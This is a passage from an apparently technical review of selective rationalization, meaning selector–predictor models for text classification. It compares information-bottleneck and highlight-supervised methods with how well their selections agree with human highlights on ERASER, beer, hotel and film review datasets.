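The first term is the label loss. The mask m has one entry per sentence, drawn from the selector's probabilities. q(y | m ⊙ x) is the probability the predictor gives to the true label y when it receives only the selected sentences, and E is the average over masks.

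The second term controls length. In it, p(mⱼ | x) is the selector's probability for sentence j of text x, while r(mⱼ) is a fixed reference that selects any sentence with probability π, regardless of the text. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector's probability is from the reference. The weight β was 1 in all their experiments. If the selector gives a sentence the probability θ, that sentence adds

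θ·ln(θ/π) + (1 − θ)·ln((1 − θ)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, a sentence adds nothing to the total loss when θ is also 0.2. It adds 1.61 when the selector is certain to pick it and 0.22 when certain to drop it. Picking a sentence for certain adds 1.39 more than dropping it for certain, so picking it lowers the total loss only if it reduces the label loss by more than 1.39.

The objective is called an information bottleneck because it favours a selection that carries as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the rest of the text. The second term does not guarantee a short selection, because if π were close to 1, the selector could include almost all of the text without penalty. Paranjape and colleagues therefore kept π at or below 0.5.

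They also avoid the unstable training that comes from sampling hard masks. They add random noise to the selector's output during training and squash the result to a number between 0 and 1, a method known as Gumbel-Softmax. These numbers change smoothly with the selector's parameters, which gives usable gradients. At test time, the selector ranks the sentences and passes on the top share π.

The preset rate controls length better than a length penalty with a target, because the penalty does nothing to prevent very short selections. On BoolQ, a selector trained with the penalty and a target of 20 per cent chose 4 per cent of the sentences on average, while one trained with the information bottleneck chose 22 per cent.

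Jain and colleagues avoided joint training altogether. Their method, FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding), has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score the importance of each word, using either the classifier's attention weights or its gradients.
2. Turn the scores into a selection of k words. This can be the k highest-scoring words anywhere in the text, or the unbroken stretch of k words with the highest total.
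3. Train a separate predictor on the selections alone.

The two options in the second step can give different results. In the invented film review, with the scores from the earlier ranking and k = 6, the highest-scoring words are "slowly but superb acting rescues" plus "ending". The best unbroken stretch is "starts slowly but superb acting rescues", which includes the less important "starts" instead of "ending".

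The importance scores do not have to explain the first classifier faithfully, since they only determine what text the second one receives. Some tasks lose very little accuracy. With 30 per cent of each film review, the second classifier reached a task F1 of 0.94, against 0.95 for a classifier with the full text. Jain and colleagues did not measure overlap with human highlights, but they used the highlights to set k, rounding their average length in each dataset to the nearest ten per cent.

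### Agreement in 2020

Paranjape and colleagues measured agreement on five ERASER datasets and on BeerAdvocate, a collection of beer reviews with separate ratings for qualities such as appearance, aroma and taste. They used the appearance ratings. The table gives token F1 in per cent.

| Dataset | Selection rate | Information bottleneck | Length penalty with a target | Full context | Random selection at the same rate (estimate) |
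|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 20% | 42.7 | 41.6 | 33.7 | 20 |
| MultiRC | 25% | 24.9 | 21.7 | 29.1 | 20 |
| Movie Reviews | 40% | 27.5 | 22.8 | 35.1 | 28 |
| BoolQ | 20% | 12.8 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 10 |
| Evidence Inference | 20% | 6.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 6 |
| BeerAdvocate | 20% | 53.1 | 49.3 | 38.4 | 22 |

The full-context model predicts from the entire text and selects nothing, so its agreement scores appear to be calculated as if it had selected the whole text. Recall is then perfect, and precision equals h, the share of the text that people highlighted, so F1 = 2h/(1 + h). On MultiRC, an F1 of 29.1 implies that h is 17 per cent, close to the 18 per cent that Jain and colleagues report for the same dataset.

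Marking everything gets a higher F1 than the information bottleneck on MultiRC and Movie Reviews, which shows how much F1 can reward length. It also shows that any precision the bottleneck gained by leaving text out didn't make up for the recall it lost. If a selector picks a share s of the text at random, its recall is s and its precision is h, the share that people highlighted, so its F1 is about 2hs/(h + s). The last column gives this F1, using the values of h implied by the full-context scores. It is approximate because texts and sentences vary in length.

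The information bottleneck scored more than twice the estimate for random selection on FEVER and BeerAdvocate, and somewhat above it on MultiRC. On the film reviews it scored about the same as random selection would, so its choice of sentences seems almost unrelated to what people marked. The predictor still reached a task F1 of 84.0 from those sentences, which suggests that film reviews contain useful clues nearly everywhere.

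The very low score on Evidence Inference has a simpler explanation. The articles are far too long for BERT, the language model behind both networks, so Paranjape and colleagues kept only the passage that best matched the question's wording. Only 51.8 per cent of those passages contained any highlighted evidence, and in the rest the selector could not agree with the annotator.

None of these selectors trained on highlights, but highlights influenced the results. Paranjape and colleagues tried selection rates from 5 to 50 per cent and tuned their models for agreement with the validation highlights. BeerAdvocate has highlights only in its test set, so they tuned on that set, which probably makes the 53.1 somewhat too high.

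### Agreement in 2025

Two of the newer methods keep the select-then-predict design. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) changed the selector's objective. MMI (maximum mutual information) is the principle of choosing the words that best predict the label. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and Yu (2025) changed the networks, using the earlier layers of BERT as the selector and the later layers as the predictor.

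Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, instead explain a classifier that has already been trained. For each review, they search for a mask that leaves the classifier confident when it receives only the unmasked words and unsure when it receives only the masked ones. They also favour masks that give neighbouring words similar values, so the selected words tend to form phrases. Their classifier reads the full review, so this is not a select-then-predict model.

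| Source | Reviews | Selection rate | Token F1 | Use of highlights in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | beer, appearance | 14.8% | 72.7 | target length |
| | beer, aroma | 14.9% | 68.7 | target length |
| | hotel, service | 15.1% | 48.6 | target length |
| | hotel, cleanliness | 14.8% | 39.8 | target length |
| Yuan and Yu | beer, appearance | 10.4 / 19.5 / 29.3% | 70.0 / 89.0 / 72.9 | possibly the design |
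| | beer, aroma | 10.6 / 19.5 / 29.2% | 69.2 / 81.9 / 65.5 | possibly the design |
| | beer, palate | 10.4 / 19.7 / 29.5% | 56.6 / 55.8 / 48.1 | possibly the design |
| | hotel | 12.8% | 49.2 | target length, possibly the design |
| Brinner and Zarrieß | film (ERASER) | varies by review | 47.3 | length for each review |

None of the three methods in the table trained its selector on highlights, but all three used highlights to set the length of the selected text for at least some results. Liu and colleagues aimed to select 15 per cent of the text because highlights in their datasets cover roughly 10 to 20 per cent. They tuned other settings by hand and did not state the criterion. Yuan and Yu tried different ways of dividing BERT's layers and used the one whose selections agreed best with highlights in their main experiments. Brinner and Zarrieß relied on highlights most, predicting the right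 length for each test review from the highlights of the other test reviews.

On the beer data, F1 for appearance rose from 53.1 in 2020 to 89.0 in 2025, at a selection rate of about 20 per cent. However, the 2020 selector had to pick whole sentences, and its predictor had to estimate a rating, which is harder than choosing between positive and negative. The data may be hard to obtain. *Unsupervised Selective Rationalization with Noise Injection* (Storek, Subbiah and McKeown, 2023) reports that the dataset was already out of circulation at BeerAdvocate's request.

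Results on film reviews are less encouraging. Brinner and Zarrieß report that highlights cover 31.4 per cent of the words in their test reviews, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 47.8 per cent, slightly more than their method's 47.3. Their method is better at finding whole phrases than the established methods they tested, with an IOU F1 of 16.3 per cent at the strict threshold of 0.5, against 12.5 for the best of the others. The two papers' F1 scores for film reviews are not directly comparable, because the 31.4 per cent highlighted here is well above the 21 per cent implied by Paranjape and colleagues' full-context score.

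Storek and colleagues later reported scores of 39.5 on FEVER and 23.8 on MultiRC for their best models, which selected 20 per cent of the sentences. These are slightly below the 2020 results from Paranjape and colleagues. The small drop may not be meaningful, because the later paper counted matching sentences and the earlier one counted tokens, but there is no sign of a gain like the one on beer reviews.

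In *Learn from A Rationalist*, Dai and Goebel (2026) tested newer selectors on film reviews and images. They chose not to measure agreement with people because they consider it the wrong target.

### Why selections differ from highlights

A low agreement score can have several causes, and training on highlights would not cure all of them.

Redundant evidence is one reason these selectors disagree with people. Liu and colleagues use the example "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much", in which either half is enough to show that the review is positive. Suppose a predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 with no text, 0.95 with either half and 0.998 with both. The label loss, −ln p, falls from 0.69 to 0.05 with the first half and then to 0.002 with the second. The second half reduces the loss by less than a tenth as much as the first, so even a small length penalty will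 make the selector leave it out. An annotator asked for all the evidence would mark both halves.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in real beer reviews. They replaced some of the highlighted words with random words from the same review and measured the predictor's loss. The loss fell quickly as the share of genuine highlighted words rose to about 60 per cent, and more slowly after that.

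Their remedy, which uses no highlights, is to train the selector to maximise the size of the vector that the predictor's encoder computes from the selection. They reason that a network responds weakly to input it has not learned to use. The size kept growing as they restored more of the highlighted words. On beer appearance, this objective raised F1 from 66.5 to 72.7, or to 75.2 when combined with the usual label loss. Exhaustive highlights would address the problem directly, because the training loss would count the missing half as an error. Highlights that mark only enough evidence to support the label would not do this, and could even teach the selector to leave out the rest.

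Some words, like "horror" in the film reviews, predict the label even though people would reject them as evidence. Beer reviews have a similar problem. Someone who likes a beer's taste usually likes its appearance too, so a selector can use praise for the taste to predict the appearance rating. Yuan and Yu found that classifiers trained only on appearance labels could also predict the aroma and palate ratings. BERT did this better than a small recurrent network with the same accuracy on appearance, which suggests that more powerful models can be more prone to the problem. As Pruthi and colleagues argue, labels alone cannot rule such words out, so this seems to be the cause of disagreement that highlights can best address.

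Length matters more than one might expect. If highlights cover a share h of the text and the selector picks a share s, then even a perfect choice of words cannot score much above

F1 = 2·min(s, h)/(s + h)

Liu and colleagues report that highlights for beer appearance cover 18.5 per cent of the text, which limits how well a selection of a different length can score. At Yuan and Yu's three selection rates, from lowest to highest, the best possible scores are about 0.72, 0.97 and 0.77. The actual scores were 0.70, 0.89 and 0.73. Most of the rise and fall therefore comes from the length of the selection, and at the lowest rate the selector did almost as well as a selection of that length allows. On palate, the precision and recall imply that highlights cover about 13 per cent of the text. The best possible score at the lowest rate is then about 0.90, far above the actual 0.57, so there the selector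 was choosing different words from the ones people highlighted.

A fixed rate also ignores differences between texts. Storek and colleagues point out that some reviews contain more relevant information than others. The unit of selection can cause a similar mismatch, since a selector that must take whole sentences will lose precision when people mark short phrases. Researchers can set a sensible rate from the average length of some highlights, as in most of these papers, and can match the unit if they know what annotators marked, without training the selector on the position of every highlight.

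Training can also fail outright. At the start, the selector picks more or less arbitrary words, and the predictor learns to predict from them. If the predictions improve, the selector is rewarded for those words and keeps picking them. The two networks can even develop a private code. Storek and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which the selector was given the label predicted by a classifier that had read the full text. The selector learned to select a full stop for positive texts and a comma for negative ones. A predictor can be very accurate with that input even though a person can learn nothing from it.

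Yuan and Yu measured how often a similar failure occurs when both networks use BERT. They counted a failure when the prediction was correct, the selection recovered at most 20 per cent of the highlight, and at least 30 per cent of the selection was punctuation and function words such as prepositions and articles. On beer aroma, 47.7 per cent of test reviews met all three conditions, although the model's accuracy was 82 per cent. They attribute the failures to BERT's final layers, which give every word in a text a similar representation and so make it hard for the selector to tell words apart.

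Several remedies work without highlights. In Yuan and Yu's comparison on short beer reviews, with 10 per cent of the words selected, their own design had an F1 of 64.0 on aroma, compared with 32.0 for the standard design with BERT. Storek and colleagues replace some of the less distinctive selected words with random ones during training, which makes a private code unreliable. This raised F1 from 19.3 to 23.8 on MultiRC and from 36.4 to 38.6 on film reviews. FRESH avoids the feedback loop by training its two networks separately. Highlights should also help, since the selector can learn from them what to pick without relying on an untrained predictor.

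Sometimes a selector disagrees with a highlight because the annotator missed good evidence. More training on the same highlights would only teach the selector to miss it too. Storek and colleagues also found the film review highlights inconsistent, with a few short phrases marked in one review and several whole sentences in another. These problems call for better annotation, most of all in the test set.

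The beer results suggest that researchers can fix much of the trouble with length and training without using highlights. The best reasons to train on highlights are therefore to teach the selector to reject predictive words that people would not accept as evidence, and to recover redundant evidence if the annotators marked all of it.

### Whether agreement is the right target

Dai and Goebel would object to treating predictive but unacceptable words as a fault. They think a selector should discover which parts of the input matter for which predictions in the training data, and these may not match human knowledge. They imagine a model that reads radiology reports and predicts cancer from the name of the hospital because of a bias in its data. A doctor would highlight the symptoms, so a score based on human highlights would penalise the model for exposing the bias. Dai and Goebel argue that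 the hospital's name is still a good rationale because it truthfully shows what the model learned and lets people see that they shouldn't rely on the prediction.

They propose judging selectors by prediction accuracy when the selector may pass on only a fixed share of the input. This method needs no annotators and does not penalise selectors for using patterns that people have not noticed. On IMDb film reviews, their largest BERT model reached an accuracy of 0.912 with about 10 per cent of the text, against 0.914 for a classifier given all of it, so its selections were nearly as good as possible by this standard.

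The argument is a convincing warning against using agreement to measure faithfulness, but accuracy has a serious weakness as a replacement. A selector that conveys information by selecting full stops and commas would score extremely well, and Yuan and Yu's failing BERT model was right 82 per cent of the time. Dai and Goebel acknowledge the danger of such hidden codes, and train a small selector to copy a larger one's selections, which they say limits the small selector's ability to develop its own code. But this depends on someone first confirming that the larger selector's choices make sense, which can't be done by measuring accuracy.

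Many users also want evidence about the case itself rather than a report on the model. A radiologist who sees the hospital's name selected learns to distrust the prediction, but still needs the symptoms to find out whether the patient has cancer. The symptoms are evidence in Pruthi and colleagues' sense, and what people would mark is a reasonable standard for evidence. Dai and Goebel partly accept this point. They consider human highlights flawed as a ground truth but see value in studying how people use selections.

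In 2020, Jain and colleagues showed people only the selected part of 100 film reviews and 100 MultiRC examples, and asked them to choose the label. Three people judged each selection, and the majority answer counted.

| Unbroken selection from | Correct on film reviews | Correct on MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| human highlights | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH | 92% | 69% |
| the jointly trained mask | 88% | 57% |
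| random choice | 84% | 65% |

On MultiRC, the FRESH predictor had a task F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.68 for a classifier given the full text, so the selector did well when judged by accuracy at a fixed length. But people who read its selections were right only slightly more often than people who read a random stretch of the paragraph, and far less often than people who read the human highlights. Someone who needs to check whether an answer is true would have good reason to prefer a selector that agrees with people.

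## Training a selector to reproduce human highlights

Researchers trained text classifiers on human highlights long before neural selectors existed. In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used the highlights in their film reviews to train a support vector machine, a classifier that gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. For each highlighted phrase, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less sure of the label for the copy. For a positive review x and its copy v, the constraint is

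w·x − w·v ≥ μ

where w holds the word weights and μ is a margin. In the invented review, deleting "superb acting rescues the ending" must lower the total by at least μ, so those words must have enough positive weight between them. Training can break the constraint at a cost, which allows for unhelpful highlights. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent. However, the classifier reads the whole review and selects nothing that a user could check.

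### Two ways to train a neural selector

A neural selector can learn to pick the highlighted text itself. DeYoung and colleagues tested two ways of training one. In a pipeline, the two networks share no parameters and train separately:

1. The selector learns to tell highlighted sentences from others. In each pass over the data, it trains on the highlighted sentences and a fresh random sample of the rest.
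2. The predictor learns to output the label from the human highlights.
3. At test time, the selector picks sentences from a new text, and the predictor labels the text from those sentences.

The predictor therefore trains on human-highlighted text but is later given the selector's output. If a MultiRC question needs two sentences and the selector finds only one, the predictor gets incomplete evidence, which it was never trained on. Training a later stage on correct inputs instead of the earlier stage's output is called teacher forcing, and the resulting mismatch is called exposure bias.

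*Reason2Decide* (2025) addresses a similar mismatch between training and use in a model that writes explanations instead of selecting text. The model first learns to explain correct labels, but in use it must explain the labels it has predicted, some of which are wrong. Training therefore includes a transition from correct labels to predicted ones. A pipeline could similarly train its predictor partly on the selector's choices. FRESH already trains its predictor on machine selections, so it largely avoids the mismatch.

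Joint training also avoids it, because both networks learn together and the predictor always receives the selector's output. In its simplest form, the loss is

L = L(ŷ, y) + (λ/n)·Σₜ CE(hₜ, pₜ)

The first term is the label loss. In the second term, n is the number of words, hₜ is 1 if the annotator highlighted word t and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the selector's probability of picking that word. The cross-entropy CE is −ln pₜ for a highlighted word and −ln(1 − pₜ) for any other word. The weight λ sets how much the highlights count relative to the label. DeYoung and colleagues also keep the penalties on length and on switches between selected and unselected words.

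Suppose the scores in the earlier ranking of the invented review are the selector's probabilities. "Superb", with a probability of 0.95, adds only 0.05 to the sum, and "but", which the annotator didn't highlight, adds 1.20. The second "the" adds the most, 3.91 of a total of 8.55, because it is part of the highlighted phrase but has a probability of only 0.02. It gives no evidence about the label, but the loss treats every highlighted word as equally important, and people usually highlight phrases.

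The cross-entropy term depends directly on the selector's probabilities, so it also gives a usable gradient for every word without requiring a sampled mask.

### The same model with and without highlights

ERASER has the most direct test of what highlights add, because DeYoung and colleagues trained the same joint model with and without them. They also trained a pipeline, BERT-to-BERT, with a separate BERT model for each stage. The task score in the table is accuracy for CoS-E and, for the other datasets, macro-averaged F1, which counts every label equally.

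| Dataset | Token F1: joint, labels only | Token F1: joint, with highlights | Token F1: BERT-to-BERT | Task score, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 0.379 | 0.692 | 0.701 | 0.903 / 0.917 / 0.733 |
| MultiRC | 0.000 | 0.456 | 0.412 | 0.648 / 0.655 / 0.633 |
| CoS-E | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.519 | 0.476 / 0.477 / 0.344 |
| FEVER | 0.000 | 0.234 | 0.812 | 0.718 / 0.719 / 0.877 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.145 | 0.920 / 0.914 / 0.860 |
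| BoolQ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.134 | 0.380 / 0.381 / 0.544 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.468 | 0.461 / 0.461 / 0.708 |

On e-SNLI, training on highlights nearly doubled the joint model's agreement with people. On MultiRC, CoS-E and FEVER, the selector trained on labels alone never overlapped with a highlight, most likely because it had stopped selecting anything. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the failures on MultiRC and CoS-E to the sampling of random masks. Training on highlights prevented the failure on all three datasets but barely changed the task scores. The predictor may have done about as well without evidence because the input also contained the question or claim.

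Film reviews were the exception. Training on highlights lowered token F1 from 0.322 to 0.285 but raised span-based IOU F1 from 0.012 to 0.124. The selector seems to have learned to pick phrases as the annotator did. Its low token F1 may be partly due to heavier highlighting in the test reviews. Highlights cover 9.35 per cent of the training reviews but, by Brinner and Zarrieß's count, 31.4 per cent of the test reviews. A selector that marked 9.35 per cent of each test review could reach a token F1 of at most 0.46, even if every word it marked was highlighted.

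The joint model still failed on BoolQ and Evidence Inference, which have the longest texts, when it was trained on highlights. In Evidence Inference, highlights cover only 1.3 per cent of the training text. A selector that gives every word a probability of 0.013 has an average cross-entropy of 0.07, against 0.69 for one that gives every word a probability of 0.5. A selector can therefore reach a low loss while selecting almost nothing, which may explain the failure. The pipeline trains on a sample of the unhighlighted sentences, which makes the highlighted ones less rare, and it reached 0.468 on the same dataset. It also used a language model trained on scientific text, while the joint model used older word vectors, so sampling may not fully explain the difference.

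The joint model also used the older word vectors on FEVER, so its score of 0.234 is hard to compare with the pipeline's 0.812. The e-SNLI results are easier to compare because both models used BERT. Their selections matched human highlights almost equally well there, but the pipeline's task score was 0.733 and the joint model's was 0.917. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that the pipeline may predict labels less well because it has to select whole sentences. This cannot explain the gap on e-SNLI, where the pipeline selected individual words.

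Exposure bias is a more likely cause, perhaps made worse by label leakage. If the predictor has learned to predict "neutral" when no premise words are highlighted, a single premise word selected by mistake will probably lead it to the wrong label. Small selection errors can therefore lower the pipeline's accuracy even when the selector imitates annotators well.

### How useful the human highlights are as input

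In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) measured how much a predictor could gain from a selector that copied people perfectly. They trained BERT on full texts and tested it on the human highlights, with the remaining text deleted. Accuracy rose from 68 to 74 per cent on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2 to 89.4 on FEVER and from 89.7 to 73.9 on e-SNLI.

In one MultiRC paragraph, a girl called Susan has five friends and calls all of them about a birthday party. The task is to judge whether "5" correctly answers how many people she called. A selector trained without highlights missed the word "five", and the predictor judged the answer false. Given the human highlight, the same predictor judged it true.

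Because BERT was unfamiliar with such fragments, Carton and colleagues trained another version on both full texts and highlights. Its accuracy on highlights was well above the full-text baseline on MultiRC and slightly above it on FEVER. On e-SNLI, it was nearly 100 per cent, which they attribute to label leakage. They suggest that the true benefit lies between the results of the two tests. That would make the potential gain large on MultiRC, small on FEVER and uncertain on e-SNLI.

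The gain on MultiRC is a net effect, since some highlights helped BERT and others misled it. BERT predicted the wrong label from 26 per cent of the highlights, but it would have labelled about 27 per cent of those examples correctly from the full text. The figures imply that highlights corrected a wrong prediction for roughly 13 per cent of all examples and made a correct one wrong for 7 per cent.

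Carton and colleagues then damaged the highlights to see how accurate a selector would need to be. They made three kinds of change:

- Dropping N per cent of the highlighted words lowers recall to 100 − N per cent.
- Adding unhighlighted words equal to N per cent of the highlight's length lowers precision to 100/(100 + N).
- Swapping N per cent of the highlighted words for others lowers both.

On MultiRC, the highlights remained better than the full text until about 40 per cent of their words were missing. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A selector for MultiRC should therefore pick too much rather than too little, provided that it finds at least 60 per cent of the highlight. On FEVER and e-SNLI, however, a selection needs more than 90 per cent recall to be better than the full text.

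*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) examines language models that receive a few examples in a prompt, then extract evidence and give an answer. Imprecise selections accounted for significantly more of the models' errors than incomplete ones. This result is compatible with that of Carton and colleagues, although the two seem to point to opposite conclusions. Carton and colleagues added words at random, which is a mild test of the harm low precision can do, because a language model's mistaken choices probably look relevant and may support the wrong answer.

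### Four changes to joint training

These results led Carton and colleagues to modify the joint loss and the way the predictor uses a selection. They made four changes:

- **Class weights.** They multiply the cross-entropy for each highlighted word by 1 + λ₁, with λ₁ set to 0, 2 or 4. At λ₁ = 4, missing a highlighted word costs five times as much as wrongly picking another word with equal confidence, which encourages high recall.
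- **Sentence-level selection.** They average the selector's raw scores over each sentence and make one decision for the whole sentence.
- **Importance embeddings.** They leave every word in the predictor's input and add one of two learned vectors to it, one meaning "selected" and the other "not selected".
- **Selective supervision.** They apply the highlight loss only when the predictor gets the correct label from the human highlight.

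For comparison, their ordinary hard mask replaces unselected words with the vector of BERT's placeholder for a hidden word. If eₜ is the vector for word t and pₜ is the selector's output, the two designs pass on:

- Hard mask: pₜ·eₜ + (1 − pₜ)·e(placeholder)
- Importance embedding: eₜ + pₜ·e(selected) + (1 − pₜ)·e(not selected)

When pₜ = 0, the hard mask removes the word, but the importance embedding only labels it as unselected, so the predictor can still use it.

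Carton and colleagues trained every combination of these changes at three weights for the highlight loss, giving 72 models each for MultiRC and FEVER. They trained 36 for e-SNLI because sentence-level selection makes no sense for its short texts. They first trained each predictor on full texts to reduce the risk of collapse. The table gives percentages for the most accurate model and three baselines.

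| Dataset | Model | Label accuracy | Token F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | BERT on the full text | 68.1 | – | – | – |
| | hard mask, labels only | 67.2 | 22.2 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| | hard mask, with highlights | 67.0 | 46.5 | 41.5 | 52.9 |
| | best model | 71.2 | 57.1 | 44.9 | 78.4 |
| FEVER | BERT on the full text | 90.2 | – | – | – |
| | hard mask, labels only | 88.3 | 22.6 | 20.5 | 25.1 |
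| | hard mask, with highlights | 90.7 | 68.4 | 61.7 | 76.7 |
| | best model | 91.5 | 81.2 | 83.5 | 79.1 |
| e-SNLI | BERT on the full text | 89.7 | – | – | – |
| | hard mask, labels only | 88.9 | 40.6 | 28.2 | 72.6 |
| | hard mask, with highlights | 87.8 | 58.7 | 47.7 | 76.0 |
| | best model | 90.1 | 59.6 | 45.5 | 86.2 |

Ordinary highlight supervision more than doubled agreement with people on MultiRC, but the model was still less accurate than BERT with the full text. The same was true on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the supervised hard mask was also slightly less accurate than the one trained on labels alone. It beat ordinary BERT only on FEVER, and by just half a point.

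Selection errors explain much of the shortfall on MultiRC. When Carton and colleagues gave the supervised model's predictor the human highlights instead of the selector's choices, its accuracy rose from 67.0 to 70.8 per cent. The selector's recall was 52.9 per cent, below the 60 per cent that the corruption test suggests it needs. The best model's recall was 78.4 per cent, but its precision was only slightly higher than the ordinary model's, which fits the finding that omissions do more damage.

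The best models beat ordinary BERT by 3.1 points on MultiRC, 1.3 on FEVER and a statistically insignificant 0.4 on e-SNLI. Carton and colleagues attribute the differences in gains to how useful the highlights are on each dataset. The amount of training data could also matter, since MultiRC has far fewer training examples than e-SNLI, and a model with fewer labels has more to learn from highlights.

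A regression over all the trained models separates the effects of the four changes. Class weights had the most consistently positive effect, and sentence-level selection clearly helped only on MultiRC. Importance embeddings raised accuracy by about 1.2 points on MultiRC and 0.6 on FEVER but lowered it by 1.0 on e-SNLI, even though the best e-SNLI model used them.

Selective supervision had no measurable effect on MultiRC and lowered accuracy on the other two datasets, by 3.2 points on e-SNLI. It was meant to focus the selector on useful highlights, but the selector became worse at finding even those, and its token F1 on them fell from 79.0 to 61.2 per cent on FEVER. Carton and colleagues suspect that losing training data did more harm than the bad highlights would have.

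The three best models all used importance embeddings, so none is strictly a select-then-predict model. Their predictors receive the full text and can rely on words marked as unselected. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a "weak guarantee" that the predictor uses the selected words. Some of the extra accuracy therefore came from weakening that guarantee, which is the main reason for having a separate selector. The regression suggests that importance embeddings account for less than half of the gain on MultiRC, so a strict model with the other changes might also have improved.

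Later designs have made a similar compromise. *Less Is Moral* (2026), which detects moral themes in text, first trains a selector with per-token cross-entropy on human highlights. It then blends the selector's output with the classifier's own attention weights:

a = (1 − α)·a(base) + α·a(highlight)

Training sets α, a number between 0 and 1. The selector can direct the classifier towards evidence that people would mark, but the unselected text still influences the prediction.

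A selector may find better evidence than the annotator did without improving the prediction. One FEVER claim is that Legendary Entertainment is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The annotator did not mark the article's statement that the company has belonged to the Wanda Group since 2016. The best model selected that sentence but still predicted that the article supported the claim.

### Whether highlights improve label accuracy

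The strongest evidence that highlights help comes from models with few labelled texts. Wang, Sharma and Bilgic (2022), in *Ranking-Constrained Learning with Rationales for Text Classification*, turned the constraint used by Zaidan and colleagues into a loss for neural networks. Let s be the model's score for the correct label on the full text and s′ its score after the highlighted sentences have gone. The loss for that pair is

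ln(1 + e^−(s − s′))

The first loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.13 when the full text scores two points higher. A second loss of the same form requires the highlighted sentences alone to score higher than the remainder. Wang and colleagues chose not to require the highlighted sentences to score higher than the full text. That requirement would force the model to treat everything outside the highlight as evidence against the label, even text that mildly supported it.

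With this loss, BERT reached 80 per cent accuracy on film reviews after training on 23 labelled and highlighted reviews. Without highlights it needed 73 labelled reviews, and the best competing method that used highlights needed 63. These counts exclude another 600 labelled reviews that Wang and colleagues used to tune the models. Their classifier reads the full text, so the result doesn't show that a strict select-then-predict model would gain as much.

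Mendez Guzman, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2024) tested a strict model in *Towards Explainable Multi-Label Text Classification*. They used 2,800 news articles that annotators had checked for eleven signs of forced labour, such as debt bondage. An article can show several signs, so the selector makes a separate selection for each sign. For example, a highlight for the retention of identity documents in one article reads "His passport was confiscated".

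They trained the selector and predictor jointly, with and without the highlight loss, using seven language models. Highlights raised the label F1 for all seven. The best of them, XLNet, rose from 0.58 to 0.64, while its agreement with annotators, measured by IOU F1, rose only from 0.19 to 0.22. An ordinary XLNet classifier with the full article scored 0.53. Surprisingly, a model that used only part of each article beat this baseline even without highlights, so the baseline may have been weak. The comparison between the two versions of the selector is more convincing, though the results varied considerably across test splits.

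When labelled text is plentiful, highlights may be a poor use of annotators' effort. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 87,252 pathology reports to identify a cancer's primary site. They then added either 96,679 highlights, each as a separate short training text, or the same number of new labelled reports.

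| Model | Measure | Original reports | With highlights added | With reports added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical Longformer | accuracy | 88.5% | 88.8% | 90.3% |
| | macro F1 | 56.7% | 57.1% | 61.1% |
| The same with phrase-level attention | accuracy | 90.0% | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| | macro F1 | 59.7% | 61.7% | 62.5% |

Extra reports were better than highlights on every measure. The comparison matches the number of items but not the time people spent on them, and a full report contains far more text than a highlight, which averages 14 words. It therefore doesn't show how best to spend a fixed annotation budget. In preliminary tests, teaching the model which tokens people had highlighted worked less well than adding the highlights as short texts.

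Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) ran the broadest recent test in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, using six datasets in 14 versions and four language models of similar size (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). They trained every combination three times with different random seeds. Their highlight loss acts on attention weights rather than a hard mask, so the models could still read the full text.

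They divided the F1 of each model trained with highlights by the F1 of the same model trained without them, so a ratio above 1 means highlights helped. The average ratio was above 1 in 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Only 10 of these 27 improvements had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely above 1. Six other combinations had an interval entirely below 1, so highlights seem to have made those models worse. These intervals are rough because each comes from only three runs.

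Eight of the 14 versions in this study come from datasets of names and grammatical phrases, where the highlights are not explanations in the usual sense. For example, the model might have to decide whether a sentence mentions a person, with the person's name as the highlight. Only HateXplain and e-SNLI contain words that people marked to justify a label. On e-SNLI, the ratios were between 0.98 and 1.00, so highlights gave no benefit.

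The largest gain in the study was on HateXplain, where training with highlights multiplied ModernBERT's F1 by 1.22, from 0.499 to about 0.61. But this was still below the 0.66 that BERT reached without highlights. Kamp and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the annotators' highlights. Keeping every word that any annotator marked worked better than keeping only the words they all marked for three of the four models, and the two methods worked equally well for GPT-Neo. This agrees with the corruption test on MultiRC, where missing evidence did more harm than extra words.

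Nobody has found a reliable way to tell in advance which highlights are worth training on. One obvious candidate is sufficiency, which measures how well a highlight preserves the prediction. Kamp and colleagues expected highlights with good sufficiency scores to help most, but found no significant relation for any model across six datasets. Metzner and colleagues removed highlights with low sufficiency before training. A mild filter raised the simpler model's macro F1 from 57.1 to 58.6 per cent, but a stricter one lowered the stronger model's from 61.7 to 61.0. Carton and colleagues tried a similar filter, selective supervision, which also failed, perhaps because a highlight that the current model cannot use may still contain something it needs to learn.

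### Texts unlike the training data

Highlights could be more useful when the test texts differ from the training texts. A classifier trained on film reviews may learn that "horror" predicts a negative review, which doesn't help it classify restaurant reviews. If highlights teach it to rely on words like "superb" instead, it should classify restaurant reviews more accurately.

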